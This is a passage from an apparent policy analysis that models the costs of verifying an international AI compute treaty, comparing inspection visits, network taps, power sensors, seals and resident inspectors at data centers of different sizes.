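*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, shows how instruments could solve this problem at existing data centers. Network taps would copy the data passing through the site and calculate a hash of each piece, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectorate would receive only the hashes, and the host would keep the data. The inspectorate could later pick hashes at random and require the host to submit the matching data to a secure set of computers, which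 would check it and report only what both sides had agreed to reveal.

Recording is therefore continuous, but auditing is periodic. In the models' terms, the taps give a computation a trace time that lasts as long as the host must keep the data, much as a tag does for a missile. The audits can also be small. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing a host that has misreported one record in a thousand.

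The working draft also divides physical checks between continuous monitoring and inspection:

| Monitored all the time | Inspected occasionally, at random |
|---|---|
| People entering and leaving, and the devices they touch | Parts that control where data can flow |
| Radio and sound signals from the servers | Whether the inspectorate's sensors work as specified |
| Cables of the taps and sensors | Who made each monitoring device |
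| The outer perimeter | Tamper-evident seals |

On most of these visits, inspectors would check the monitoring equipment rather than the AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes that inspectors examine randomly chosen chips or racks at the largest sites for signs of tampering with the remote monitors.

The physical checks are essential because taps monitor only the traffic that passes through them. Cankaya and colleagues would put the taps on the links between the data center and the outside world. The taps wouldn't directly stop a secret computation, but they would make it hard to send out the results unnoticed. Someone could still get around them by carrying a storage drive out of the building. The cost of continuous monitoring, M, therefore has to include guarding the site as well as buying the taps.

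### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated the feasibility of each method and the time needed to design and introduce it:

| Method | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips during visits | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of exits and perimeter | High | Under 2 years |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 1 or 2 years |
| Locating chips by their response times | High | 2–4 years |
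| Repeating part of a declared computation to check it | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A secure processor beside each chip, in a tamper-proof enclosure | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. They had low confidence in most of the estimates and called their assumptions very optimistic. Their report gives two different times for the limits on data flow, which suggests the numbers are rough.

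In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the more advanced methods, judging that states couldn't yet verify rules on data center computations but could after five years of serious effort. One workable scheme would need verification hardware in the data centers and a separate data center, trusted by both sides, where they could check sensitive records without revealing them. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that a developer could spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so small sites would need verification too.

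The working draft sets deployment within weeks or months as a design requirement, not a forecast. This limits the system to existing technology, and nobody has yet shown that such a system would withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could evade the technical layers until much more research is done. They consider whistleblower programs ready to start, but can't say how well the programs would work.

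Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative." The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are already usable, because the companies collect them anyway, but chips that securely count their own operations still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them, or five and a half to eight years in total.

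Power sensors have advanced since then. Ansari reported that software could distinguish training from other work with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but that no one had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes such a test, with training runs hidden among declared inference. A power meter outside the chips picked up the regular rhythm of training and caught most of the disguised runs within a day. About one in seven runs using the best disguise went undetected for a day, but that disguise required 93% more computing to produce an equally good model.

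That penalty would also give visiting inspectors and whistleblowers more time to expose a training run. On the same chips, a run that normally takes 30 days would take 58. But the sensors still need testing at a realistic scale. The measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) come from one Nvidia H200, while a large data center may have 100,000 chips.

### What is known about cost

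No published study appears to compare the total cost of on-site inspections with that of continuous monitoring at data centers. Prices or rough indications of cost exist for only a few of the components.

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and at the OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, earn $80,000–130,000 a year. Senior machine-learning engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000–3 million. Salaries for a resident team of 30, as at Votkinsk, would cost $2.4–3.9 million a year at the inspectors' rates and $15–90 million at the engineers' rates.

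An inspectorate wouldn't need to pay all its staff engineers' salaries. Technicians can learn to count chips and check seals, but reading code or deciding whether an alarm is genuine takes rarer skills. Continuous monitoring needs some of the same experts to interpret its data, so high expert pay raises M as well as the cost of a visit, and mostly favors whichever method requires fewer expert decisions. The working draft aims to automate as much of the work as possible, partly because millions of computations could need screening every day.

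The working draft's goal is for equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the computing hardware at a one-gigawatt data center at $12–20 billion, so the 10% goal would allow up to $1.2–2 billion and the 1% goal up to $120–200 million. Both goals are guesses at what governments and companies would accept, and the real equipment could cost more or much less. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small sum for materials. A version that could withstand a foreign intelligence agency would surely cost more.

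Development costs matter less if many sites share them. If a "medium" method took 200 experts a full year at senior engineers' pay, their salaries would total $100–600 million. Divided among 100 data centers, that is $1–6 million each, excluding manufacturing and installation.

Short equipment lifetimes could matter more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. If a change in AI methods made equipment useless after two years, its annual cost would be about 51% of its purchase price at the interest rates used earlier, compared with about 11% if it lasted ten years. Inspectors can learn new rules more easily than a sealed device can be updated, which is one reason the working draft calls for checks that the inspectorate can reprogram without new hardware.

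Scher and Thiergart discuss costs but give no figures. They expect that existing networking equipment could limit data flow with little modification, but warn that extra physical security could be expensive. The limits might also prevent a site from generating images or video, which take far more data than text. That lost output would be a daily disruption cost, unlike the temporary interruption from an inspection visit.

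### The price of secrecy

An inspector who can read code may see a model's weights and the methods used to develop it. Scher and Thiergart write that, in some possible futures, this information could be comparable in sensitivity to the locations of nuclear weapons. They suggest that inspectors could live on site with limited contact with their home country until the secrets were out of date, which might take from months to a couple of years. At a salary of $500,000, six months of isolation would add $250,000 to the cost of each inspector's visit. An inspectorate that had to isolate its inspectors would probably keep the same people on site, since it would already be paying them to live there.

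Instruments can reveal less, because a hash or a power reading doesn't contain the model. But they stay in the building all year, and the host has to be sure they aren't secretly sending anything else. Cankaya and colleagues would let the host see everything their device transmits. The host would also have to store the recorded data for as long as the agreement required, and the two sides would have to build and guard the secure computers that check it.

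None of these proposals estimates the cost of protecting secrets at a data center. The closest precedent is the roughly $100 million for secure communications around Magna. Secrecy can also prevent an agreement. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws a lesson for AI from the 1963 test-ban talks, when inspections offered both reassurance and opportunities to spy. The resulting treaty did not cover underground tests, which required intrusive inspection.

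### What feasibility ratings can show

Feasibility ratings can't fill these gaps because they mostly assume that money is no obstacle, so a method can be rated highly feasible and still be unaffordable. Scher and Thiergart's time estimates assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They also assume that governments could easily find the thousands of people needed to carry out many of the methods. The rating for counting chips is the same whether inspectors do it once a year at ten sites or every week at a thousand.

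Ratings of effectiveness are a little more useful for cost models because they give some indication of p. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections "high" and remote video inspections "medium," but without probabilities an inspectorate can't work out how many video inspections would replace one visit. Their ratings also mainly concern the location of chips, so they can't be applied to training runs.

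The ratings show which methods an inspectorate could choose from at a given time. If secure monitoring hardware takes five years to develop, then under an agreement that begins sooner, the inspectorate has to choose among visits, resident inspectors, ordinary cameras and switching chips off. A low estimate of M for the finished hardware doesn't help during those years, but it does affect how long the inspectorate should plan to employ a large staff and whether it should pay for the research now.

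## A worked comparison for data centers

To compare visits with continuous monitoring at a data center, an inspectorate needs to know how long a violation would last and a set of prices. The duration follows from the size of the site. Some prices have published sources, but nobody has published a price for a treaty inspector's trip or a tamper-proof network tap. The calculation below is original, and every input without a source is labeled as a guess or an assumption.

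### How size sets the duration

A training run takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, X. If a site has N chips and each performs s useful operations a second, the run lasts

D = X/(Ns)

seconds. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes a useful rate of 40% of this, or s = 4 × 10^14. Scher and colleagues assumed 50% of the peak rate in faster 8-bit arithmetic when they priced runs on a newer chip. For an H100, that would make s about 10^15 and every run 2.5 times shorter.

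A run of 10^26 operations, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took, lasts 289 days on 10,000 chips, 29 days on 100,000 and 2.9 days on a million. Of these, only the run on 10,000 chips lasts for months, like the runs that concern Baker and colleagues.

Such sites already exist. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Newer chips count for more. At Meta's Los Lunas site, Epoch AI counts 53,100 of Nvidia's B300 chips as 134,000 H100s, or about 2.5 each. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for three American sites and sizes from interface, a technology policy think tank, for Europe.

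| Site | H100-equivalents | Run of 10^26 operations | Run of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU "AI factory," largest size | 25,000 | 116 days | 28 hours |
| Planned EU "gigafactory," smallest size | 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 3.8 days | 54 minutes |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 2.8 days | 41 minutes |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 2.0 days | 28 minutes |

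These durations are shrinking. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some sites have grown faster. CoreWeave's data center in Denton, Texas, had the equivalent of 7,800 H100s in May 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 250,000 by the end of June 2026. A 10^26 run there would take a year at the first size and 12 days at the second.

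At the other extreme, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen chips would take about five years to perform the 10^24 operations that the draft bans, but they could reach 10^22, the level at which a run needs approval, in 18 days.

### Visits cost the same per chip at any size

Under Poisson timing, a 90% chance of catching a run takes 2.3/(pD) visits a year, with D in years. If every visit during the run finds it (p = 1) and a visit costs $100,000, the results are:

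| Chips | Duration of a 10^26 run | Visits a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 3 | $0.29 million |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 29 | $2.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 290 | $29 million |

The cost is about $29 per chip per year in every row. Ten times as many chips finish the run in a tenth of the time, so the inspectorate needs ten times as many visits. In general, the visit cost per chip-year is

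v = −ln(1 − P*) cs/(pX),

where s is now in operations a year. Compared with the price of the hardware, $29 is very little. The price that Scher and colleagues give works out at about $31,000 per H100, so visits would cost about a tenth of a percent of that a year.

The $100,000 per visit is partly a guess. It covers four technicians and two machine-learning engineers for ten working days each, including time for travel and preparation. Their time costs about $69,000 at annual pay of $130,000 per technician and $500,000 per engineer, both within the published pay ranges. Travel expenses add $30,000, based on a guess of $5,000 per person.

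The assumption that p = 1 is much stronger. It requires that the engineers can read the running code and can reach it before the host reacts. A host can save a half-trained model to disk, start a lawful job, and resume training after the team has left. An unannounced visit therefore achieves little if the team needs an hour to get from the gate to a terminal.

If inspectors do get there in time, the host gains nothing by splitting the run into shorter stretches, because under Poisson timing the chance of detection depends only on the total time the forbidden code is running.

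Using fewer chips doesn't help the host avoid detection. If it trains on only 1% of the chips at a million-chip site, the run takes 289 days instead of 2.9, and inspectors who check 300 random chips on each visit still have a 95% chance per visit of finding one used in the run. At 290 visits a year, detection would be almost certain within a few days, so the worst case for inspectors is a run that uses the whole site.

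A host might also split the run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about this because groups of as few as 5,000 chips might train a large model together. If the host uses 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, the run takes 29 days, the same as at one site with 100,000 chips. If the inspectorate visits every site at a rate proportional to its number of chips, each site gets about 1.5 visits a year, and the 20 sites together get 29. The chance that at least one visit finds the run is still 90%.

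This makes a quota of visits per chip much safer than a quota per site. If a treaty set a quota of 29 visits a year for a 100,000-chip site, and the site then doubled in size every seven months, the chance of catching a 10^26 run there would fall from 90% to 19% over two years.

### What the instruments cost

Continuous monitoring costs a fixed amount, F, per site plus g per chip. Every number in this table except the pay rates is a guess. We assume the equipment lasts five years and use the same interest rate as before.

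| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watch on exits and perimeter | Two people at all hours, or ten staff | $1.3 million per site |
| Interpretation of data | One engineer | $0.5 million per site |
| Cameras | 200, at $3,000 each installed | $125,000 per site |
| Upkeep | Repairs and spare parts | $75,000 per site |
| Network taps | One for every 256 chips, at $10,000 | $8.10 per chip |
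| Seals | One for each eight-chip server, at $15, replaced yearly | $1.90 per chip |

F is therefore $2 million and g is $10. The tap spacing follows *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which suggests that each tapped group could be as small as a few hundred chips at sites doing only inference. Sites with lawful training would need larger groups or much faster taps, so $10 is optimistic for them.

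Monitoring is cheaper than visits if F + gN is less than vN, or

N > F/(v − g).

For a ban on runs of 10^26 operations, this gives about 105,000 chips. If g is more than $29, monitoring is never cheaper than periodic inspection, however large the site.

For an H100, the system overview's 1% goal comes to about $310, or $65 a year over five years, and its 10% goal to about $650 a year. Equipment that only just met the 1% goal would therefore cost more than twice as much as the visits. To compete with the visits, it must cost less than about $140 per chip, or 0.45% of the hardware cost.

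Newer chips make the comparison more favorable to instruments. If one tap still covers 256 B300s, the same equipment monitors 2.5 times as much computing power, and g falls to about $4 per H100-equivalent. The break-even size is then about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

### Lower thresholds and resident inspectors

A stricter ban shortens the forbidden run and so raises the visit cost per chip. Lowering X from 10^26 to 10^25 raises that cost tenfold, and lowering X to 10^24, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, raises it a hundredfold. The last three columns give the site size above which instruments are cheaper than visits.

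| Banned run | Visits, per chip-year | If g = $10 | If g = $65 | If g = $650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | $29 | 105,000 chips | Never | Never |
| 10^25 operations | $291 | 7,100 chips | 8,900 chips | Never |
| 10^24 operations | $2,907 | 690 chips | 700 chips | 890 chips |

The choice of threshold therefore matters more than the exact price of the instruments. At a threshold of 10^24, instruments are cheaper than inspections at every large data center, even if the instruments cost 10% as much as the chips.

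No inspectorate would pay the highest of these visit costs, because keeping one team at the site would be far cheaper. A run of 10^24 operations on a million chips takes 42 minutes, so catching it with visits would take 80 teams a day and cost $2.9 billion a year. Keeping a team of the same size (six people) on duty at all hours takes about 30 staff, with five sharing each post. Their pay would be $7.6 million a year, and a guessed $50,000 each for housing and travel brings the total to $9.1 million.

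Human inspection therefore never has to cost more than about $9.1 million per site, the price of 91 visits. Resident inspectors become cheaper than visits above about 310,000 chips for a 10^26 ban and above about 3,100 chips for a 10^24 ban. The lower figure supports the choice of ongoing access over visits in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which uses the 10^24 threshold.

The cap holds only if six people can recognize a forbidden run before it finishes. A job that takes over a million chips would be hard to miss on the site's list of running jobs, if the operator has not falsified the list. The cost of residents depends very little on the number of chips, which gives them a cost advantage at the largest sites. At a site with a million H100s, the instruments would cost $12 million a year and the residents $9.1 million. If the site had the same computing power in B300s, the instruments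 would cost about $6 million a year, less than the residents.

### Removing chips

A host can remove chips overnight, but the next inspection can still find them missing, so the time between visits depends on how quickly the host could use them elsewhere. If the host takes 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, those chips will need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations but only 29 days to perform 10^24. The IAEA's timeliness goals follow the same logic, but they use the time it takes to make a weapon instead of the length of a computing run.

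Counting chips doesn't require engineers, so a visit by the four technicians alone would cost about $44,000. If 1,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 300 is again enough. Two evenly spaced visits a year would cost $88,000 and find the theft after 101 days on average. By then the stolen chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, enough to violate a 10^24 ban but not a 10^26 ban.

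Under the stricter ban, the technicians would have to visit every four weeks. That would cost about $570,000 a year, still less than the $1.4 million for cameras and guards at the exits. If the host took 10,000 chips, it could finish a 10^24 run in under three days. Visits that frequent would cost $5.5 million a year, more than the cameras and guards. The removal would also be easy to spot at the exits, because 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers.

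A host who knows the inspection date could bring the chips back for the count. Seals would reveal this, because removing a server from its rack breaks the seal. Sealing 12,500 servers would cost $188,000, or about $39,000 a year if the seals lasted five years. Counts and seals need no new technology, so in this comparison visits could start sooner than continuous monitoring and would also be cheaper.

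Random checks are bad at detecting small thefts. The draft agreement allows up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities. If 17 were missing from a site with 100,000, inspectors would need to make about 12,700 random checks to have a 90% chance of noticing. Monitoring the exits or checking every seal would be more practical.

### Brief misuse that leaves no trace

Whatever the size of the site, some violations last only hours. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, as the hardest violation to detect. The chips, model and power use may all look normal.

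If the misuse lasts six hours and leaves no evidence, inspectors need about 3,400 visits a year to have a 90% chance of catching it, at a cost of $336 million. If it lasts one hour, the cost is about $2 billion. Only continuous coverage is affordable, and it must suit the type and duration of the misuse. For example, a power meter that takes a day to recognize a disguised training run would miss an hour of forbidden inference.

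Network taps suit this violation because they preserve traces of it for longer. If the host must keep the records for 90 days, six hours of misuse across the whole site will affect about 0.28% of them. An auditor who checks 830 records at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one that is affected. If the host misused only 1% of the chips, the auditor would need to check about 83,000 records, which is feasible only with software. The inspectorate can also repeat the audit later with better software, so the host has to hide the misuse from future methods as well as current ones.

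### Stopping a sample or stopping the site

Inspectors may have to take chips out of service to examine them. The current rental price gives a rough value for the lost output. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026, without a long-term contract. Customers often pay less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. At these prices, a day's output from one H100 is worth roughly $66 to $94.

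| What stops for a day | Lost output per visit |
|---|---|
| 300 chips | $20,000–28,000 |
| 300 servers with eight chips each | $158,000–226,000 |
| A whole site with 100,000 chips | $6.6–9.4 million |
| A whole site with a million chips | $66–94 million |

Stopping 300 chips raises the visit cost per chip-year from $29 to between $35 and $37. If each sampled chip is in a different server and the whole server has to stop, the cost rises to between $75 and $95. Inspectors could avoid most of this added cost by working faster, since stopping the 300 servers for an hour would cost less than $10,000. They would also need to sample far fewer chips to catch a run that uses the whole site, because almost any chip they picked would be part of it.

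If each inspection required stopping the whole site, visits would be impractical. At a site with 100,000 chips, 29 one-day stops a year would cost the host between $191 million and $274 million, compared with $3 million for instruments. A site with a million chips would be closed for 80% of the year.

Rental prices may overstate the loss because servers are sometimes idle. Epoch AI notes that data centers typically use only 60–80% of their power capacity, partly for this reason. Rental prices may also understate the loss, because chips in a large training run work in step, and stopping one server can hold up thousands of others until a spare takes over. Replacement chips are also hard to rent. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 10% of B300 listings.

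Prices also change a lot over the life of an agreement, so an inspectorate should recalculate the disruption cost every year or two. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026.

### One budget for all the sites

The 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory have a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, all 99 would have 17 million. Smaller sites probably have older chips, so 15 million seems a reasonable guess. In September 2026, when the directory covered 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that they had 44% of the world's AI computing power. If the 99 sites have about the same share, another 19 million H100-equivalents are at sites outside the directory.

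For a 10^26 ban, visits to the 99 large sites would cost about $440 million a year, more than double what the IAEA spent on safeguards in 2019. Instruments at those sites would cost somewhat less, between $260 million and $350 million, depending on how many of the chips are new.

Visits are much cheaper than instruments at smaller sites. Suppose the other 19 million H100-equivalents are in sites of 10,000 each. Visits would cost about $550 million a year, while instruments at all 1,900 sites would cost nearly $4 billion, almost all of it fixed. Using instruments at the large sites and visits at the small ones would cost between $0.8 billion and $0.9 billion, compared with about $1 billion for visits everywhere. These totals exclude headquarters, research and the search for secret sites.

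### The cheaper method in each case

The table compares the annual cost per site of inspection visits, monitoring instruments and resident inspectors, at a required detection probability of 90%. The largest site has B300s, and the smaller ones have H100s. The costs exclude disruption, on the assumption that visits stop only a few chips for a short time. The last column shows what an inspectorate could achieve with only $1 million a year per site, with results listed in order of site size.

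| Violation | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | A million H100-equivalents | With $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 10^26 operations | Visits, $0.3 million | Visits or instruments, $3 million | Instruments, $6 million | Ten visits catch over 99%, 55% and 8% |
| Run of 10^25 operations | Instruments, $2.1 million | Instruments, $3 million | Instruments, $6 million | Ten visits catch 55%, 8% and 0.8% |
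| Run of 10^24 operations | Instruments, $2.1 million | Instruments, $3 million | Instruments, $6 million | Ten visits catch 8%, 0.8% and 0.08% |
| Removal of 1% of the chips, under a 10^26 ban | Visits and seals, $0.1 million | Visits and seals, $0.1 million | Visits and seals, $0.2 million | About 22 visits find the gap in nine days on average |
| Six hours of misuse without a trace | Instruments, $2.1 million | Instruments, $3 million | Instruments, $6 million | Ten visits catch 0.7% at any size |

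The table's results in favor of instruments depend on the taps working against a determined state, which nobody has yet shown. Until someone does, the alternative for short runs and brief misuse is a resident team at $9.1 million per site. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is three times the cost of instruments but less than 0.3% of the cost of the chips.

### How sensitive the results are

The next table changes one assumption at a time for a ban on runs of 10^26 operations.

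| Change | Visits, per chip-year | Instruments are cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $29 | 105,000 chips |
| Required detection probability of 50% | $9 | Never |
| p = 0.5 | $58 | 42,000 chips |
| p = 0.1 | $291 | 7,100 chips |
| Visits cost $50,000 | $15 | 440,000 chips |
| Engineers earn $3 million | $95 | 53,000 chips |
| Two engineers spend six months in isolation after each visit | $174 | 12,000 chips |
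| Chips use 8-bit arithmetic | $73 | 32,000 chips |
| Evidence remains for 30 days | $26 at 10,000 chips, $3 at a million | Never |
| A visit follows every outage | $29 | 118,000 chips |
| One false alarm per 10,000 chips a year leads to a visit | $29 | 220,000 chips |

The per-visit detection probability, p, has the widest plausible range of these inputs. It could be close to 1 if inspectors can read the code and close to zero if they can't, and the break-even size falls with it from 105,000 chips to a few thousand or fewer. An inspectorate should settle what inspectors may see before negotiating the number of visits. Higher pay for engineers affects the break-even size less than expected because it raises the cost of interpreting the instruments' data as well as the cost of inspections.

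Evidence that lasts 30 days would make visits cheaper at every size, since even the fastest run would remain detectable for a month. About 28 visits a year, or $2.8 million, would be enough at any site. But the evidence would have to be something like a log that the host can't alter, and making such a log trustworthy requires some of the same equipment as continuous monitoring.

False alarms matter more at data centers than at most sites because data centers have so many chips. If one chip in 10,000 causes a visit each year, a site with a million chips will have 100 of these visits a year, costing $10 million. At a rate of about one in 5,200, instruments never become cheaper than periodic inspection. The system overview points out that a mismatch in the records could come from cheating or from a cosmic ray changing a single bit. An inspectorate would need a way to settle most mismatches remotely,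 or staff who live near the largest sites.

Random outages hardly affect the result. With 98% availability and outages averaging three days, the instruments would be working for at least part of a 2.9-day run more than 99% of the time. A host that waits for an outage before starting has a much better chance of hiding a run, and that chance rises with the size of the site. With 100,000 chips, a 10^26 run is almost certain to outlast the outage. With a million, the host would have a 38% chance of finishing before the instruments recovered, and a team that took three days to arrive would be too late to catch the run in progress.
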